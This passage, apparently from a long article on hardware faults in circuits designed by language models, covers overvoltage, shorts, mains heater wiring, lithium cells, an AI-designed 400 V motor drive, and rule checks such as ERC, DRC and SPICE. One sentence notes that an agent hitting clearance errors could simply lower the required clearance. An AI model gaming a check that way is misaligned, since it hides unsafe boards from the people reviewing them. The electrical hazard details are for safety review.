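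A 3.3 V signal damages a 1.8 V input by driving current through the input's protection diode. Microchip's *4.1 Absolute Maximum Electrical Characteristics* allows no more than 0.3 V above the supply on a pin. A similar limit for an input with a 1.8 V supply would be 2.1 V. The diode starts to conduct at about 2.4 V, which leaves 0.9 V across the resistance of the output driving the signal. If that resistance is 50 Ω, the current is 0.9 ÷ 50 = 18 mA for as long as the signal is high. The chip may still work, which makes the fault hard to spot. For a slow signal, two resistors are enough to fix the problem. With 10 kΩ in series and 12 kΩ to ground, the input gets 3.3 × 12 ÷ 22 = 1.8 V.

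Two outputs joined together are harmless while both are high or both are low. When one is at 5 V and the other at 0 V, the only resistance between them is inside the pins, so the current is 5 V ÷ (25 Ω + 25 Ω) = 100 mA, or 2.5 times the maximum for each pin. A language model can create this fault when it assigns two functions to one pin. An Uno's pins start up as inputs, so the fault may have no effect until the program sets both pins as outputs.

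A linear regulator lowers a voltage by turning the difference into heat. If it drops 12 V to 5 V for the relay coil, it produces (12 V − 5 V) × 0.5 A = 3.5 W of heat, more than the 2.5 W that reaches the coil. A common regulator without a heatsink warms by roughly 50 °C per watt, which would put it 175 °C above room temperature. Most regulators shut themselves down before then, so the relay would open when the regulator overheated and close again when it cooled. Higher input voltages produce more heat, and *How not to fry your Arduino?* works through a case with 7.5 W at the same current. A switching regulator, which chops the supply into pulses, would waste about 0.3 W.

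### How one fault spreads

Every part on a supply rail gets the same voltage, so a fault on the rail can destroy all of them. Suppose a model connects the heater controller's 12 V relay supply to the Uno's 5V pin. This puts 12 V on the microcontroller, which has an absolute maximum of 6 V, on the temperature sensor, which has a maximum of 7 V, and on the chip that handles the USB connection. The Uno's regulator can't prevent this, because it controls only the current that passes through it, and the current from the relay supply enters the rail after the regulator. Rugged Circuits says people often assume that the regulator will hold the rail at 5 V whatever happens.

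If the Uno is also plugged into a computer's USB port, the excess voltage can then push current backwards through the transistor that selects the power source and into the port, which can damage the computer. The fuse on the Uno's USB line gives little protection because it reacts to current rather than voltage and needs time to heat up. It's sensible to disconnect the Uno from the computer before testing an unfamiliar circuit for the first time.

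An overvoltage on one signal pin can spread to the whole 5 V rail if the pin's protection diode fails as a short circuit. If the diode instead burns out and leaves an open circuit, only that pin is likely to be destroyed.

Models can also make a rail's voltage too high by specifying the wrong resistor, even when all the wiring is correct. King and colleagues found that even designs close to working had wrong values for the feedback resistors, which set a regulator's output voltage. A typical regulator outputs 0.8 × (1 + R₁ ÷ R₂) volts, so 52.5 kΩ and 10 kΩ give 5 V. If the model specifies 100 kΩ for R₁ instead, the output is 8.8 V, enough to destroy the Uno's chip and the sensor. King and colleagues note that the remaining errors of stronger models, such as wrong component values, are less likely to leave a circuit completely inoperable. Such errors can still be dangerous, since the regulator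 in this example works but supplies 8.8 V to every component on the rail.

Human mistakes show how quickly components can fail. The builder in *Don't do what I just did! (a cautionary tale)* switched on a battery-powered circuit while a 12 V car charger was connected to the battery. A capacitor burst in less than half a second. After replacing it, the builder found that the surge had also destroyed the microcontroller board. In *Burnt my arduino and motor driver when connecting them to a solenoid*, a forum member said the builder had caused the damage by turning up the supply voltage to free a stuck mechanism, which increased the current and destroyed the Arduino.

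### Damage caused by control code

A program can destroy a correctly wired circuit. Suppose someone adds a reversible fan to the heater controller. The fan's motor needs an H-bridge, which has four switches arranged in two legs. In each leg, an upper switch connects to the supply and a lower switch connects to ground. The motor connects the midpoints of the two legs. Turning on the upper switch of one leg and the lower switch of the other runs the motor in one direction, and turning on the other two switches instead reverses it.

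If the program turns on both switches in the same leg, current flows directly from the supply to ground. With a 12 V supply and two MOSFETs of 0.08 Ω each, the current could reach 12 ÷ 0.16 = 75 A, and each MOSFET would give off 450 W of heat. Many power supplies would shut down first, but a large battery would not. The MOSFETs could fail within milliseconds, possibly before the motor moves at all.

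The same fault can occur for a few microseconds at a time. A MOSFET takes a moment to stop conducting, so if a program switches off the upper one and immediately switches on the lower one, both may be on briefly. If this happens thousands of times a second to control the motor's speed, the switches overheat. The code needs a short pause, called dead time, between the two steps. For most people, a driver chip such as the L293D is a better solution. It uses a single input for both switches of a leg, so it can't turn them on together.

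Language models sometimes get motor code wrong. In the discussion *Running a motor with Minima R4 and L293D motor sheild*, someone used ChatGPT's code with a ready-made motor board. The code wrongly assumed that the driver chip's inputs connected directly to the Arduino's pins. The motor didn't run, but nobody reported any damage.

Code can also wear parts out. Zucconi's list includes the Uno's EEPROM, memory that keeps its contents without power. The manufacturer specifies about 100,000 writes per location, and each write takes around 3.3 milliseconds, so a loop that keeps writing to one location could reach the limit in under six minutes. Relay contacts also have a limited life, often about 100,000 operations at full load. If the heater program switches the heater on below 20 °C and off above it, small fluctuations in the reading near 20 °C could operate the relay every second and use up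 that life in 28 hours. Switching on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C avoids the problem. Worn contacts may also weld together and leave the heater on, which is far more dangerous than a relay that can no longer turn it on.

### Reported cases

The best-known case comes from Ben Eater, who makes popular videos about building computers on breadboards. In January 2026, Eater posted a picture of a component burning on a breadboard and asked, "Anyone else out there vibe circuit-building?" "Vibe" building means following a model's output without studying it. The post also showed a chatbot apparently agreeing that the mistake Eater had explained to it caused the fire.

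Eater probably didn't destroy the component by accident. In the discussion thread *Anyone else out there vibe circuit-building?*, one commenter assumed that someone with Eater's experience was demonstrating the danger, and another thought one community-college class would be enough to avoid the error. The commenters didn't establish which model was involved, what Eater had asked it or whether it had designed the entire circuit. If Eater recognised the fault before powering the circuit, the post isn't an example of an unsuspecting builder losing a part, though a model may still have designed a circuit that burns. One commenter also recalled high-school classmates short-circuiting 9 V batteries with no AI involved.

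In a better-documented near miss, described in *Safety Announcement*, Inq wanted to measure a house's electric current with a clamp-on sensor and an ADS1115, a chip that turns voltages into numbers. Google's AI advised connecting the clamp directly to the chip. The circuit worked well with a clothes iron drawing about 8 A, but this was no evidence that the circuit was sound. Inq then read the chip's datasheet and realised that the input fell below the chip's minimum permitted voltage during half of each mains cycle, and that a load near the clamp's 20 A limit would have destroyed the chip. The clamp puts out about 1 V at 20 A, which means negative peaks of −1.4 V, and the chip's limit is 0.3 V below ground. If one side of the clamp was grounded, the iron had already taken the input past that limit, to nearly −0.6 V.

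When Inq pointed out the flaw, the AI agreed and promised a revised circuit that would work flawlessly. A later version added about 14 capacitors, including one that the diagram seemed to place in series with the power wire. That would have cut off the chip's power without damaging it. When Inq questioned this, the AI said its diagram was ambiguous.

Models can also give dangerous advice about an existing circuit. *Chat Debugging* (2026) studied students who used AI to find faults in real circuits. ChatGPT misread one student's photograph and said that a TL074 amplifier chip was wired to the wrong pins. After a second photograph, it gave a more confident answer about pins 4 and 11, the chip's power pins. A student who moved the supply wires to match might have destroyed the chip without fixing the original fault.

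Language models have also warned users about such errors. *An LLM Saved My ATtiny85 From Certain Death* (SQLServerCentral) describes a plan to power a motor that drew 75 mA, or 105 mA on starting, from a microcontroller pin with a 40 mA limit. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all caught the error from the shopping list before the parts were ordered. *WIP* (2026) describes a student who told GPT-4o they needed to connect an 11.1 V battery to an LED. GPT-4o warned of the risk and explained how to calculate the resistor. Both errors appear in many tutorials, so models should be good at catching them.

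None of these people, except possibly Eater, lost a part because of a model's wiring, but this is weak evidence that such losses are rare. Hardly anyone reports a destroyed $2 chip, and a beginner who burns one often can't tell whether the advice was wrong or they misplaced a wire. The accounts are also a poor guide to current models, since several don't identify the model and GPT-4o is years old. Given how often models made wiring errors in the board tests, some builders have almost certainly destroyed parts by following a model's instructions, but nobody knows how many.

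### What a mistake costs

Replacing a sensor or MOSFET destroyed on a breadboard usually costs a dollar or two, and an official Arduino Uno costs less than $30. A damaged laptop port is more expensive. For cheap parts, the delay can be more annoying than the price. One writer at SQLServerCentral often pays more for shipping a second order than for the parts in it, and waits another week.

A wrong connection on a printed circuit board can make the whole batch useless. The student who built *chump* (2026), a simple 4-bit computer, paid $48 for a four-layer board, which worked the first time. Weber, in *Hardware makers*, lost $600 and three weeks on 50 boards whose pads didn't match a component. Weber was launching a product to help with such mistakes, but the $600 is plausible because $12 a board is an ordinary price. The far higher estimate from Dumont and colleagues applies to complex commercial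 boards. Posch considers an AI-designed board a nice shortcut for a quick one-off prototype. At hobby prices that is reasonable, if the builder can afford to throw the first batch away and the board doesn't switch anything dangerous.

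## Wrong connections that injure people or start fires

Most mistakes in low-voltage circuits are tolerable if the builder can afford to throw away a batch of boards. In a circuit that handles mains electricity, large batteries or heat, the same kinds of wrong connection can injure someone, and the circuit may seem to work perfectly until then.

### What makes a circuit dangerous

The danger depends on the voltage a person can touch, the current the supply can deliver, the energy the circuit stores and what the device controls. A circuit that is harmless in one of these respects can be deadly in another, so running on 12 volts does not by itself make a project safe.

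Voltage drives current through the body. According to EMF-Portal's *Limit values*, a healthy adult should not touch more than 50 V of alternating current (AC, as in the mains) or 120 V of direct current (DC, as from a battery) for longer than three seconds. The limits for children are half as high.

For fires and burns, the current a supply can deliver matters more than its voltage. If a stray wire shorts a small 12 V adapter, the adapter usually shuts down. A car battery has the same voltage but can push hundreds of amps through the wire, enough to make it glow red. If a ring causes the short instead, it burns the finger inside it. Neither supply would give a shock through dry skin.

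Large capacitors can hurt someone even after the device is unplugged, because they may stay charged for minutes. A 5 V circuit can also kill people by opening a gas valve, even though the electricity in the circuit isn't dangerous.

A correct circuit can be more dangerous than a faulty one. GPT-4's circuit supplied Jansen's nixie tube with 5 V, which was too low to light it, whereas the correct design has 170 V on the board.

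### Current through the body

The standard reference on electric shock is IEC 60479-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, *Effects of current on human beings and livestock* (2018), guides committees that write safety standards. It isn't for manufacturers, and nobody should design a product to stay just below its thresholds.

The first three rows below come from EMF-Portal's *Background information for limit values*, which uses the 2005 edition and assumes that current flows from the left hand to both feet. The last row comes from Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Electrical hazards*.

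| Mains-frequency current | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mA | Any | Barely felt, if at all |
| 5 mA | More than 6 seconds | The person may be unable to let go |
| 40 mA | More than 2 seconds | The heart may go into ventricular fibrillation |
| 500 mA | 30 milliseconds | The heart may go into ventricular fibrillation |

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's muscle fibres contract out of step, so the heart stops pumping blood. Sources differ slightly on how much current is dangerous. For example, Electrical Installation Guide's *Protection against electric shock* treats 30 mA near the heart as seriously dangerous. These differences are small compared with the current the mains can drive through a person.

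At 220 V, about half of people with dry hands and a large area of contact have a hand-to-hand resistance of 1,350 Ω or less. Through 1,350 Ω, 230 V drives about 170 mA (230 ÷ 1,350), more than four times the 40 mA in the table. Legrand's *Power Guide* gives a similar current of 147 mA at 220 V and a maximum disconnection time of 0.18 seconds. North America's 120 V is less dangerous but can still kill. It drives 64 mA through 1,875 Ω, the median resistance at 100 V.

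Feeling only a tingle from a live wire is no evidence that the circuit is safe, because the skin's resistance varies. Fish and Geddes explain in *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body* (2009) that a dry, calloused hand can have a resistance of over 100,000 Ω, which would limit the current at 230 V to about 2 mA. The tissue beneath the skin has only about 300 Ω, so a cut or wet hands can remove most of the protection.

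Alternating current is especially dangerous because it makes the hand muscles contract, so the person can't let go. Fish and Geddes report that more than 99% of adults cannot let go at 22 mA, and that above 18 mA through the chest, breathing stops for as long as the shock lasts. A tighter grip and sweat lower the skin's resistance, so the current rises. For shocks longer than two seconds, Fish and Geddes put the fibrillation threshold at 50 mA for mains current and 150 mA for direct current.

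The fuse in the heater controller won't protect anyone from this shock. The heater draws 4.3 A at 230 V, so the fuse might be rated at 5 A, and the 170 mA flowing through a person is too little to blow it. A residual-current device (called a GFCI in North America) protects people much better. It compares the current going out with the current coming back and switches off the power when they differ by more than a set amount, typically 30 mA in Europe and 5 mA in North America. But it can't detect a person who touches live with one hand and neutral with the other, because all the current comes back.

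### The heater controller's mains side

In the correct design, the relay interrupts the live wire. If a model puts the relay in the neutral wire instead, the heater still turns on and off, because breaking either wire stops the current. But when the heater is off, the whole heating element remains at 230 V. Someone who touches the element while also touching a radiator or another earthed object could receive the full 170 mA.

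A meter connected across the element reads zero, just as it would in the correct design, because both ends are at the same voltage. Only a measurement from the element to earth reveals the danger. In countries where a plug fits the socket either way round, even the correct design has this fault in one of the two plug positions, so it needs a relay that switches both wires.

If the model leaves out the earth wire, the heater still works normally. Suppose a live wire later comes loose and touches the metal case. With an earth wire and a total loop resistance of 1 Ω, 230 A would flow and blow the fuse almost at once. Without an earth wire, the case would stay live and could shock anyone who touched it.

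Fires are more likely to start because the heater won't turn off. If the relay's contacts weld together, the heater stays on whatever the program does. If a coat is covering it, most of the heat stays inside. A heater containing 1 kg of aluminium would warm by about 1 °C per second at first, and could get hot enough to scorch cloth within a few minutes.

A broken sensor wire can keep a heater running nonstop. The TMP36 temperature sensor puts out 0.5 V at 0 °C and 0.01 V more for each degree above that. If its supply wire comes off, its output falls to about 0 V, which the program reads as −50 °C, so it keeps the heater on. The program should reject impossible readings and turn the heater off, but this won't help if the sensor has fallen behind a cold window, where its readings are low but possible.

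The independent thermal cut-out protects against all of these overheating faults, provided it is close enough to the heater to get hot. It must interrupt the heater's current. If a model connects it in series with the relay coil instead, the cut-out will only switch off the coil when it trips, and welded contacts will stay closed and keep the heater on. Once tripped, the cut-out should stay open until a person resets or replaces it, since one that closes again as it cools will let the heater keep reheating whatever overheated.

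A bad joint can start a fire even at normal current. At 120 V the heater draws 8.3 A, so a loose screw terminal with a resistance of 0.1 Ω would produce about 7 W of heat (8.3² × 0.1), enough to melt the plastic around a small terminal. The fuse won't blow, because the current is normal, and the cut-out won't trip if it is near the heater rather than the terminal.

A heater controller with any of these weaknesses can pass every functional test, because those tests check only normal operation, not what happens when a part fails or someone touches the device.

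### A 5 V supply with no isolation

A user might ask a model for the smallest and cheapest way to power a controller from the mains. One well-known answer is a capacitor in series with the live wire. The capacitor lets through only a small alternating current, equal to 2π × frequency × capacitance × voltage. For 1 microfarad at 50 Hz and 230 V, that is 2π × 50 × 0.000001 × 230 = 0.072 A. Diodes turn part of this into direct current and hold the output at 5 V, enough to run a small microcontroller.

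This supply has no isolation from the mains because its circuit ground connects directly to the neutral wire. With the plug one way round, everything on the 5 V side is within a few volts of earth and seems safe to touch. If the plug is reversed or the socket is wired wrongly, the circuit ground is at 230 V and the voltage of the 5 V rail follows it. A meter between the rail and the circuit ground reads 5 V in both cases.

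Anyone who then touches a bare sensor lead and something earthed gets a shock of about 170 mA. The capacitor doesn't limit this current, because the path from the mains through the circuit's ground bypasses it. Plugging the microcontroller into a laptop could put mains voltage on the laptop's metal parts.

Manufacturers use this kind of supply in sealed plastic products with nothing conductive to touch, but it is a poor choice for the heater controller, which has a sensor on a wire and a USB socket. The supply also needs a capacitor designed for connection across the mains, because an ordinary one may short-circuit and send the full mains voltage into the diodes. The clearest warning in the netlist is a net that contains both a mains terminal and a low-voltage pin.

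### A shorted lithium cell

A fully charged lithium-ion cell has a voltage of 4.2 V, far too low to shock anyone through the skin. But a large current flows if a model connects both terminals to the same net, or if it leaves out the fuse and a loose wire bridges the terminals. If the total resistance of the cell and wire is 60 milliohms, the current is 4.2 ÷ 0.06 = 70 A and the power is 4.2 × 70 = 294 W.

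If 40 of those 60 milliohms are inside the cell, the cell receives two-thirds of the heat, about 196 W. A common cylindrical cell weighs about 45 grams and needs roughly 45 joules to warm by 1 °C, so it would warm by more than 4 °C per second. Within half a minute it could pass 130 °C, near the point where its internal layers break down and it starts to produce its own heat. Disconnecting the wire no longer helps then, and the cell may vent burning gas.

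The other 98 W heats the wire. Thin breadboard wire melts at around 20 A, so it may break the circuit before the cell overheats, though its insulation may be on fire by then. Many cells contain a part that limits the current, but bare cells taken from old battery packs may not. A fuse close to the cell costs almost nothing and protects both the cell and the wire.

If a model's circuit connects a lithium cell directly to a 5 V rail, with no charging chip, the cell is pushed past its 4.2 V limit. The circuit seems to work because the cell does charge, but the cell may catch fire hours later when nobody is watching.

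### One fault must not cause injury

Engineers assume that something in every device will eventually fail. According to the Electrical Installation Guide, the basic rule in the IEC's shock protection standard is that people must not be able to reach dangerous live parts, and the metal they can reach must not become dangerous. The rule applies in normal use and after any single fault.

Under IEC 62368-1, a standard for audio, video and computing equipment, a designer identifies each source of energy, assigns it a class and places safeguards between it and any person or material it could harm (Seaward, *Product Safety Standards for Audio Visual and Information Technology Equipment*, 2021).

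| Class | Effect on a person | Effect on materials | Safeguards for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May be felt but isn't painful | Unlikely to catch fire | None |
| 2 | May be painful but is unlikely to injure | May catch fire under some conditions | At least one |
| 3 | Can injure | Can catch fire and spread flames | Two, or one reinforced safeguard |

The last column covers protection from contact. A class 1 source may become painful after a single fault, but it must not become likely to injure someone.

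The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2020), which has the same text as the IEC's 2018 edition, puts the neutral wire in class 3. A reversed plug or a break elsewhere in the building's wiring can bring neutral to 230 V, but beginners, and presumably some models, treat it as harmless because it is normally close to earth voltage. The IEC's newer edition, *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023), keeps the same approach of classes and safeguards.

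A room heater is covered by a different standard, the one for household appliances, but the method works just as well for it. Insulation around the live wires is one safeguard against shock, and the earthed case is another. The thermostat program prevents overheating in normal use, and the cut-out prevents it if the program, sensor or relay fails.

Two safeguards are only better than one if the same fault can't disable both. A second temperature sensor connected to the same Arduino Uno is useless if the program freezes. A safeguard can also fail unnoticed. If a heater's earth wire breaks, the heater still works, but a later fault may kill someone. Using a language model for the whole design adds another shared weakness, because a single error about a hazard may lead the model to leave out both safeguards against it.

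The standard also requires two safeguards between an ordinary person and a class 3 source, but it allows a skilled person to work near one because training is expected to keep them from touching it. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions with the lid off is usually an ordinary person doing work that requires this training.

### How much review a design needs

It makes sense to decide how much review a design needs before asking a model to produce it. The table is a practical guide and doesn't replace a safety standard.

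| Type of design | Examples | Worst likely result | Review before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low voltage, limited current | Sensor and display on a USB port | Destroyed parts or a small burn | The builder checks every connection against the datasheets |
| Battery or heating | Robot with lithium cells; 12 V heating pad | Fire or serious burns | Someone competent in electronics also checks the charging, fuses, wire sizes and temperature limits |
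| Mains or high voltage | Heater controller; motor drive; nixie clock | Death or a house fire | Someone experienced with such equipment checks the schematic, the layout and the finished device |
| Medical or safety function | Pill alarm; gas detector | Injury because the device failed to act | Specialists design and test it to the relevant safety standard |

A sensible limit for the first row is 60 V DC or 25 V AC, from a supply that can deliver no more than about 15 W. The heater controller's 5 V, 1 A relay supply is well within this limit. But a design belongs in the most dangerous row that fits any part of it, so the complete controller needs the mains equipment review as well as the heating checks.

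Builders can often make a project safer by buying the dangerous part ready-made. To control a lamp, for example, they can have the Arduino Uno send a signal to a certified remote-controlled socket, which avoids any mains wiring. Doing the same with a heater removes most of the shock hazard, but the program can still leave the heater on, so it needs its own cut-out.

The risk in the medical and safety row doesn't depend on voltage. Jansen's six unusual devices included a pill alarm and glasses that sounded a tone to help people with impaired vision avoid obstacles. Both are electrically harmless, but a person who relied on them could miss a dose or walk into something if a wire came loose. Jansen says that generated designs should not be used for safety-critical purposes, and these prototypes come close to being safety-critical.

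### A 400 V motor drive designed by AI

In *Power Circuit AI*, Hetrich, Sahu and colleagues tested how well language models can design equipment that is dangerous even when it works. The researchers work at ABB, a large manufacturer of motor drives, so they were well placed to judge the results. They asked the models to design a drive for a 1.5 kW, 400 V three-phase motor, with a braking circuit to absorb the energy the motor returns when it slows down.

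Several agents shared the work, all using ordinary language models with no extra training. One agent expanded the request into a specification, adding details it had left out, such as an 8 kHz switching frequency and a maximum air temperature of 40 °C. Another chose the parts. A third wrote the netlist as a Python program and, as in King and colleagues' system, revised it until it passed an electrical rule check. The layout went through a similar loop with a design rule check.

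The system produced a parts list, a schematic and a fully routed board that passed both checks. Experts who then reviewed the design for Hetrich and colleagues found that the schematic lacked the diodes that should be across the drive's seven power transistors. Without them, voltage spikes from the motor's windings, like those from a relay coil without its diode, could destroy the transistors as soon as the drive started to run a motor. The schematic also lacked capacitors close to the transistors to reduce such spikes.

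The layout had more direct safety problems. Its conductors were too close together to meet the requirements for clearance (the shortest distance through air) and creepage (the shortest distance along the board's surface). A voltage surge can then jump the gap, or dust and moisture can form a conducting path that slowly chars the board. The layout also left no room for a heatsink and made all the tracks the same width, whether they carried motor current or a tiny control signal. If that width was 0.25 mm, a common default, a motor current of 3 A could heat the track to well over 100 °C above its surroundings.

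The published parts list suggests further problems that Hetrich and colleagues don't discuss. It contains no fuse, though an installer could add one outside the drive. The resistor meant to drain the main capacitors is 1 MΩ and rated for 0.25 W. At the drive's 565 V it would dissipate 565² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.32 W, so it would run too hot and might eventually fail.

Those capacitors are the drive's main hazard after someone unplugs it. The two 470-microfarad capacitors are in series, so together they act as 235 microfarads. At 565 V they store ½ × 0.000235 × 565² = 37.5 joules, perhaps a quarter of the energy in a typical defibrillator shock. A person who touched both ends could receive about 500 mA at first, fading over roughly a quarter of a second. Fish and Geddes put the fibrillation threshold for such short shocks at about 500 mA. The voltage would take about a minute and a half to fall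 to 120 V with all the resistors in the schematic working, and more than two minutes if the overloaded one burned out.

The schematic's control connector also has a ground pin that is unsafe to treat as earth. The pin is connected to the negative side of the rectifier, which converts the incoming mains to direct current. On an ordinary 400 V supply, it stays roughly 160 to 325 V below earth. This is normal inside a motor drive, and a specialist would put isolation between the connector and the control electronics. A hobbyist might instead plug in an Arduino that is connected to a laptop, which would connect the laptop to that voltage too.

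Hetrich and colleagues don't report building or powering the board. They describe the design as logically complete but say it needs work on the layout and missing parts. They also claim that the method protects against common errors such as unconnected nets and invented parts, which is too strong a conclusion from one design. The design is better evidence that agents can make every connection in a 400 V schematic pass the software's checks and still produce a board that is unsafe to switch on. The paper doesn't name the models, and newer ones might well include the diodes.

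### Injuries and dangerous advice

Published accounts of bad wiring advice from AI mostly describe near misses and damaged parts. Headphonesty's *Audiophile Almost Ruins His System's Sound Quality Thanks to Bad AI Advice* collects several from audio hobbyists, including amplifier designs with the output tied to ground. The most dangerous is a suggestion to disconnect the safety earth to remove hum. This often stops the hum, so the user has reason to think the advice was good, but an insulation fault could then make the metal case live.

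In the article's main story, a chatbot made the opposite mistake. It told a customer that it was unsafe to use a three-pin power cord with a double-insulated device that had a two-pin inlet. The retailer and the cord's manufacturer both said it was fine. The retailer had a reputation to defend, but the advice is correct if the cord fits properly, because a double-insulated device doesn't need an earth connection. False alarms like this are harmless in themselves, but people who get enough of them may start to ignore correct warnings.

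None of Headphonesty's examples involves an injury, and neither does Inq's near miss with the current sensor or Eater's burning component. Nobody knows how many people have been hurt by circuits designed by language models. Electricity injures more than 30,000 people a year in the United States and kills about 1,000, and an accident report on a faulty homemade heater may well not include the source of its wiring diagram.

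## What automatic checks catch before a person reads the design

A heater controller with its relay in the wrong wire still heats the room, so a trial run won't reveal the fault. Software can check the design for faults before anyone orders parts. The checks below are roughly in the order a builder would run them, starting with the two that come free with KiCad and take seconds.

### Electrical rule check

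An electrical rule check (ERC) reads the schematic and each pin's electrical type, such as input, output, power input or passive. The types come from the part's symbol in the design library. For every net, the software looks up each pair of pin types in a table that marks the combination as allowed, doubtful or forbidden. For example, it reports an error if a net joins the outputs of two logic chips. It also reports unconnected pins and power inputs on nets with no power source.

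The check usually misses the same fault on an Arduino Uno. The Uno's pins can be inputs or outputs, so its symbol normally gives them the type "bidirectional", and the table allows two bidirectional pins to be connected. The check therefore depends on accurate symbols. If an agent draws its own symbol and marks every pin as passive, the check can report almost no errors for that part.

An ERC also can't detect when a pin is connected to the wrong thing. Dumont and colleagues give the example of a microcontroller's reset pin. The ERC confirms that something is attached to the pin, but not that the reset circuit matches the datasheet. They also mention the feedback resistors of a voltage regulator, where the fault is even harder to see.

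Suppose a regulator must supply 1.0 V to a processor. The upper feedback resistor connects to the output and the lower one to ground, and the regulator keeps the point between them at a reference voltage, here 0.6 V. The output is then 0.6 V × (1 + upper resistor ÷ lower resistor).

| Upper resistor | Lower resistor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 6.67 kΩ | 10 kΩ | 0.6 × (1 + 0.667) = 1.0 V |
| 10 kΩ | 6.67 kΩ | 0.6 × (1 + 1.5) = 1.5 V |

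A processor core made for 1.0 V may have an absolute maximum of about 1.1 V, so swapping the two resistor values could destroy it at the first power-up. An electrical rules check (ERC) wouldn't catch the swap because it doesn't use those values, and both versions have the same nets with every pin connected.

An ERC also misses faults that depend on the firmware. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* points out that when firmware controls a switch, the schematic must make clear which signal level turns it on and what state it starts in, and that an ERC can't determine this. If the heater controller lacks the 10 kΩ resistor that keeps the heater off during start-up, the ERC reports no fault because the MOSFET's gate is still connected to pin 8.

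The electrical rules check (ERC) is worth running because so many bad designs fail it. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks designs in several layers. Basic electrical faults, including ERC errors, accounted for 47% to 73% of the system's rejections, depending on the task set and its difficulty.

### Design rule check

A design rule check (DRC) compares the board layout with the netlist and a list of minimum sizes and distances. It reports anything below a minimum, along with short circuits and unrouted connections. It would catch two tracks 0.1 mm apart on a board whose factory needs at least 0.15 mm, but it would miss the swapped resistors because the copper is the same whether or not they are swapped.

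A design rule check (DRC) can pass an unsafe mains board if the minimum clearance is set too low. KiCad's usual default is 0.2 mm, which is fine for a sensor board. Mains and low-voltage copper should be several millimetres apart, and 6 mm is a common target at 230 V, but a 0.5 mm gap passes under the default. The 400 V motor drive that Hetrich and colleagues generated passed its DRC with conductors too close together, presumably because nobody had entered the larger distances.

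The builder should enter the required clearances for mains voltage before the layout begins. An agent that keeps getting clearance errors can remove them by moving the tracks or by reducing the required clearance, so the builder needs to check the values entered again at the end.

### Comparison with datasheet rules

A design rule check (DRC) needs a finished layout. Comparing the design with datasheets requires only the schematic, so it makes sense to do that before paying for any layout work. Siemens' *PCB design best practices* (2023) likewise places automated analysis of each net before simulation and layout.

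PCBSchemaGen is the most thoroughly tested example of an automatic check. A language model reads each chip's datasheet, gives every pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground or MOSFET gate, and records what the chip requires. Ordinary code then checks the netlist against these records and fixed rules. The same design always gets the same result because this step doesn't use a language model.

| Check | What the design must have | Fault that Zou and colleagues show |
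|---|---|---|
| Power and ground separation | Supply and ground on different nets, and a power source that reaches every pin that needs one | A regulator's enable pin on a net with no voltage source |
| Compatible pin roles | No net with pins whose roles conflict | Upper and lower outputs of a gate driver swapped |
| Part templates | The support parts that each type of chip needs | Current-sensing amplifier without a 1 nF capacitor across its inputs |
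| Known circuit patterns | A standard arrangement, such as a half-bridge, where the circuit calls for one | Inductor on the supply rail instead of the regulator's switching pin |
| Power rules | Gate resistors, isolation and enough capacitors on high-voltage rails | A MOSFET's separate return pin for the gate driver joined to its main current path |

An ordinary electrical rules check (ERC) would accept a gate driver with its outputs swapped, because each output still drives a gate. The driver would turn on the wrong MOSFET each time.

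Each design gets a score from 0 to 1 based on its most serious type of fault and the number of such faults. For basic electrical faults, the score is 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − errors ÷ 10), so the regulator with one unpowered enable pin scores 0.39. The software sends the model the name of the faulty pin, and the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, passed 81.3% of the time with this feedback and 57.7% when the feedback showed only that a design had failed.

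GPT-5.4 was the strongest model, or close to it, in both sets of PCBSchemaGen's tests. It passed 94.0% of the time on 62 tasks that the researchers wrote and 79.3% of the time on 165 tasks based on public schematics. A pass means that PCBSchemaGen's own checker accepted the design, so the reliability of these figures depends on the checker.

Zou and colleagues tested the checker by giving 300 designs to an engineer with more than ten years' experience, who didn't know the checker's verdicts. The engineer found faults in 10 of the 150 designs the checker had accepted (6.7%) and approved 4 of the 150 it had rejected. This is unusually good evidence, but with samples this small, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. One engineer reading schematics may also miss faults that would show up in bench tests.

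An electrical rule check (ERC) alone caught considerably fewer problems than all the layers together. It passed 98.3% of the easy designs and 84.9% of the harder ones, while 88.1% and 72.4% passed every layer. About 10% of the easy designs and 15% of the harder ones that passed the ERC therefore failed a later check.

The swapped feedback resistors would probably pass all five layers. Zou and colleagues list no rule that calculates a regulator's output voltage, although someone could write one. Their checks also don't cover heat or the circuit's behaviour over time, and they warn that passing them does not replace safety certification. They had one design built, a 5,000 W power converter, after an engineer spent about two hours on the layout. It worked the first time, but this is a single example that they chose.

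### SPICE simulation

A SPICE simulation takes in the netlist, a mathematical model of each part and the voltages applied to the circuit. It finds the voltages at which the currents flowing into each net add up to zero, moves forward a tiny step in time and repeats the calculation. The result is a set of graphs, and someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, such as any voltage above 1.05 V on the 1.0 V rail.

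With that limit in place, the simulation catches the swapped resistors because the rail settles at 1.5 V. It also shows the voltage spike from a relay coil without a diode, but the height of the spike depends on the MOSFET's model. If the model leaves out breakdown, the simulated spike can be thousands of volts too high.

A simulation doesn't detect a wrong pinout. Suppose a language model draws a symbol for the TMP36 temperature sensor and numbers the pins backwards because it misread the pin diagram, which is drawn from below. The simulation connects the pins by name, so "supply" and "ground" are correct and the output is the expected 0.70 V at 20 °C. On the real board, supply and ground are swapped and the sensor gets hot. Zou and colleagues note more generally that SPICE takes the netlist as given and can't confirm the choice of chip or its package's pinout.

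A full simulation isn't practical for many hobby circuits. King and colleagues note that microcontrollers, digital sensors and communication modules often have no suitable models. Even where models exist, setting up the inputs takes time. The builder can still simulate the most important parts, such as the regulator or the relay driver, and replace the Uno's pin with a 5 V source and a 25 Ω resistor.

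A simulation tests a circuit only under the conditions someone thought to include. A heater controller without a thermal cut-out works correctly in a simulation of normal use. The omission shows up only if the builder simulates a relay that is stuck closed, and a builder who thought of that fault would probably have included the cut-out.

### Review by a second language model

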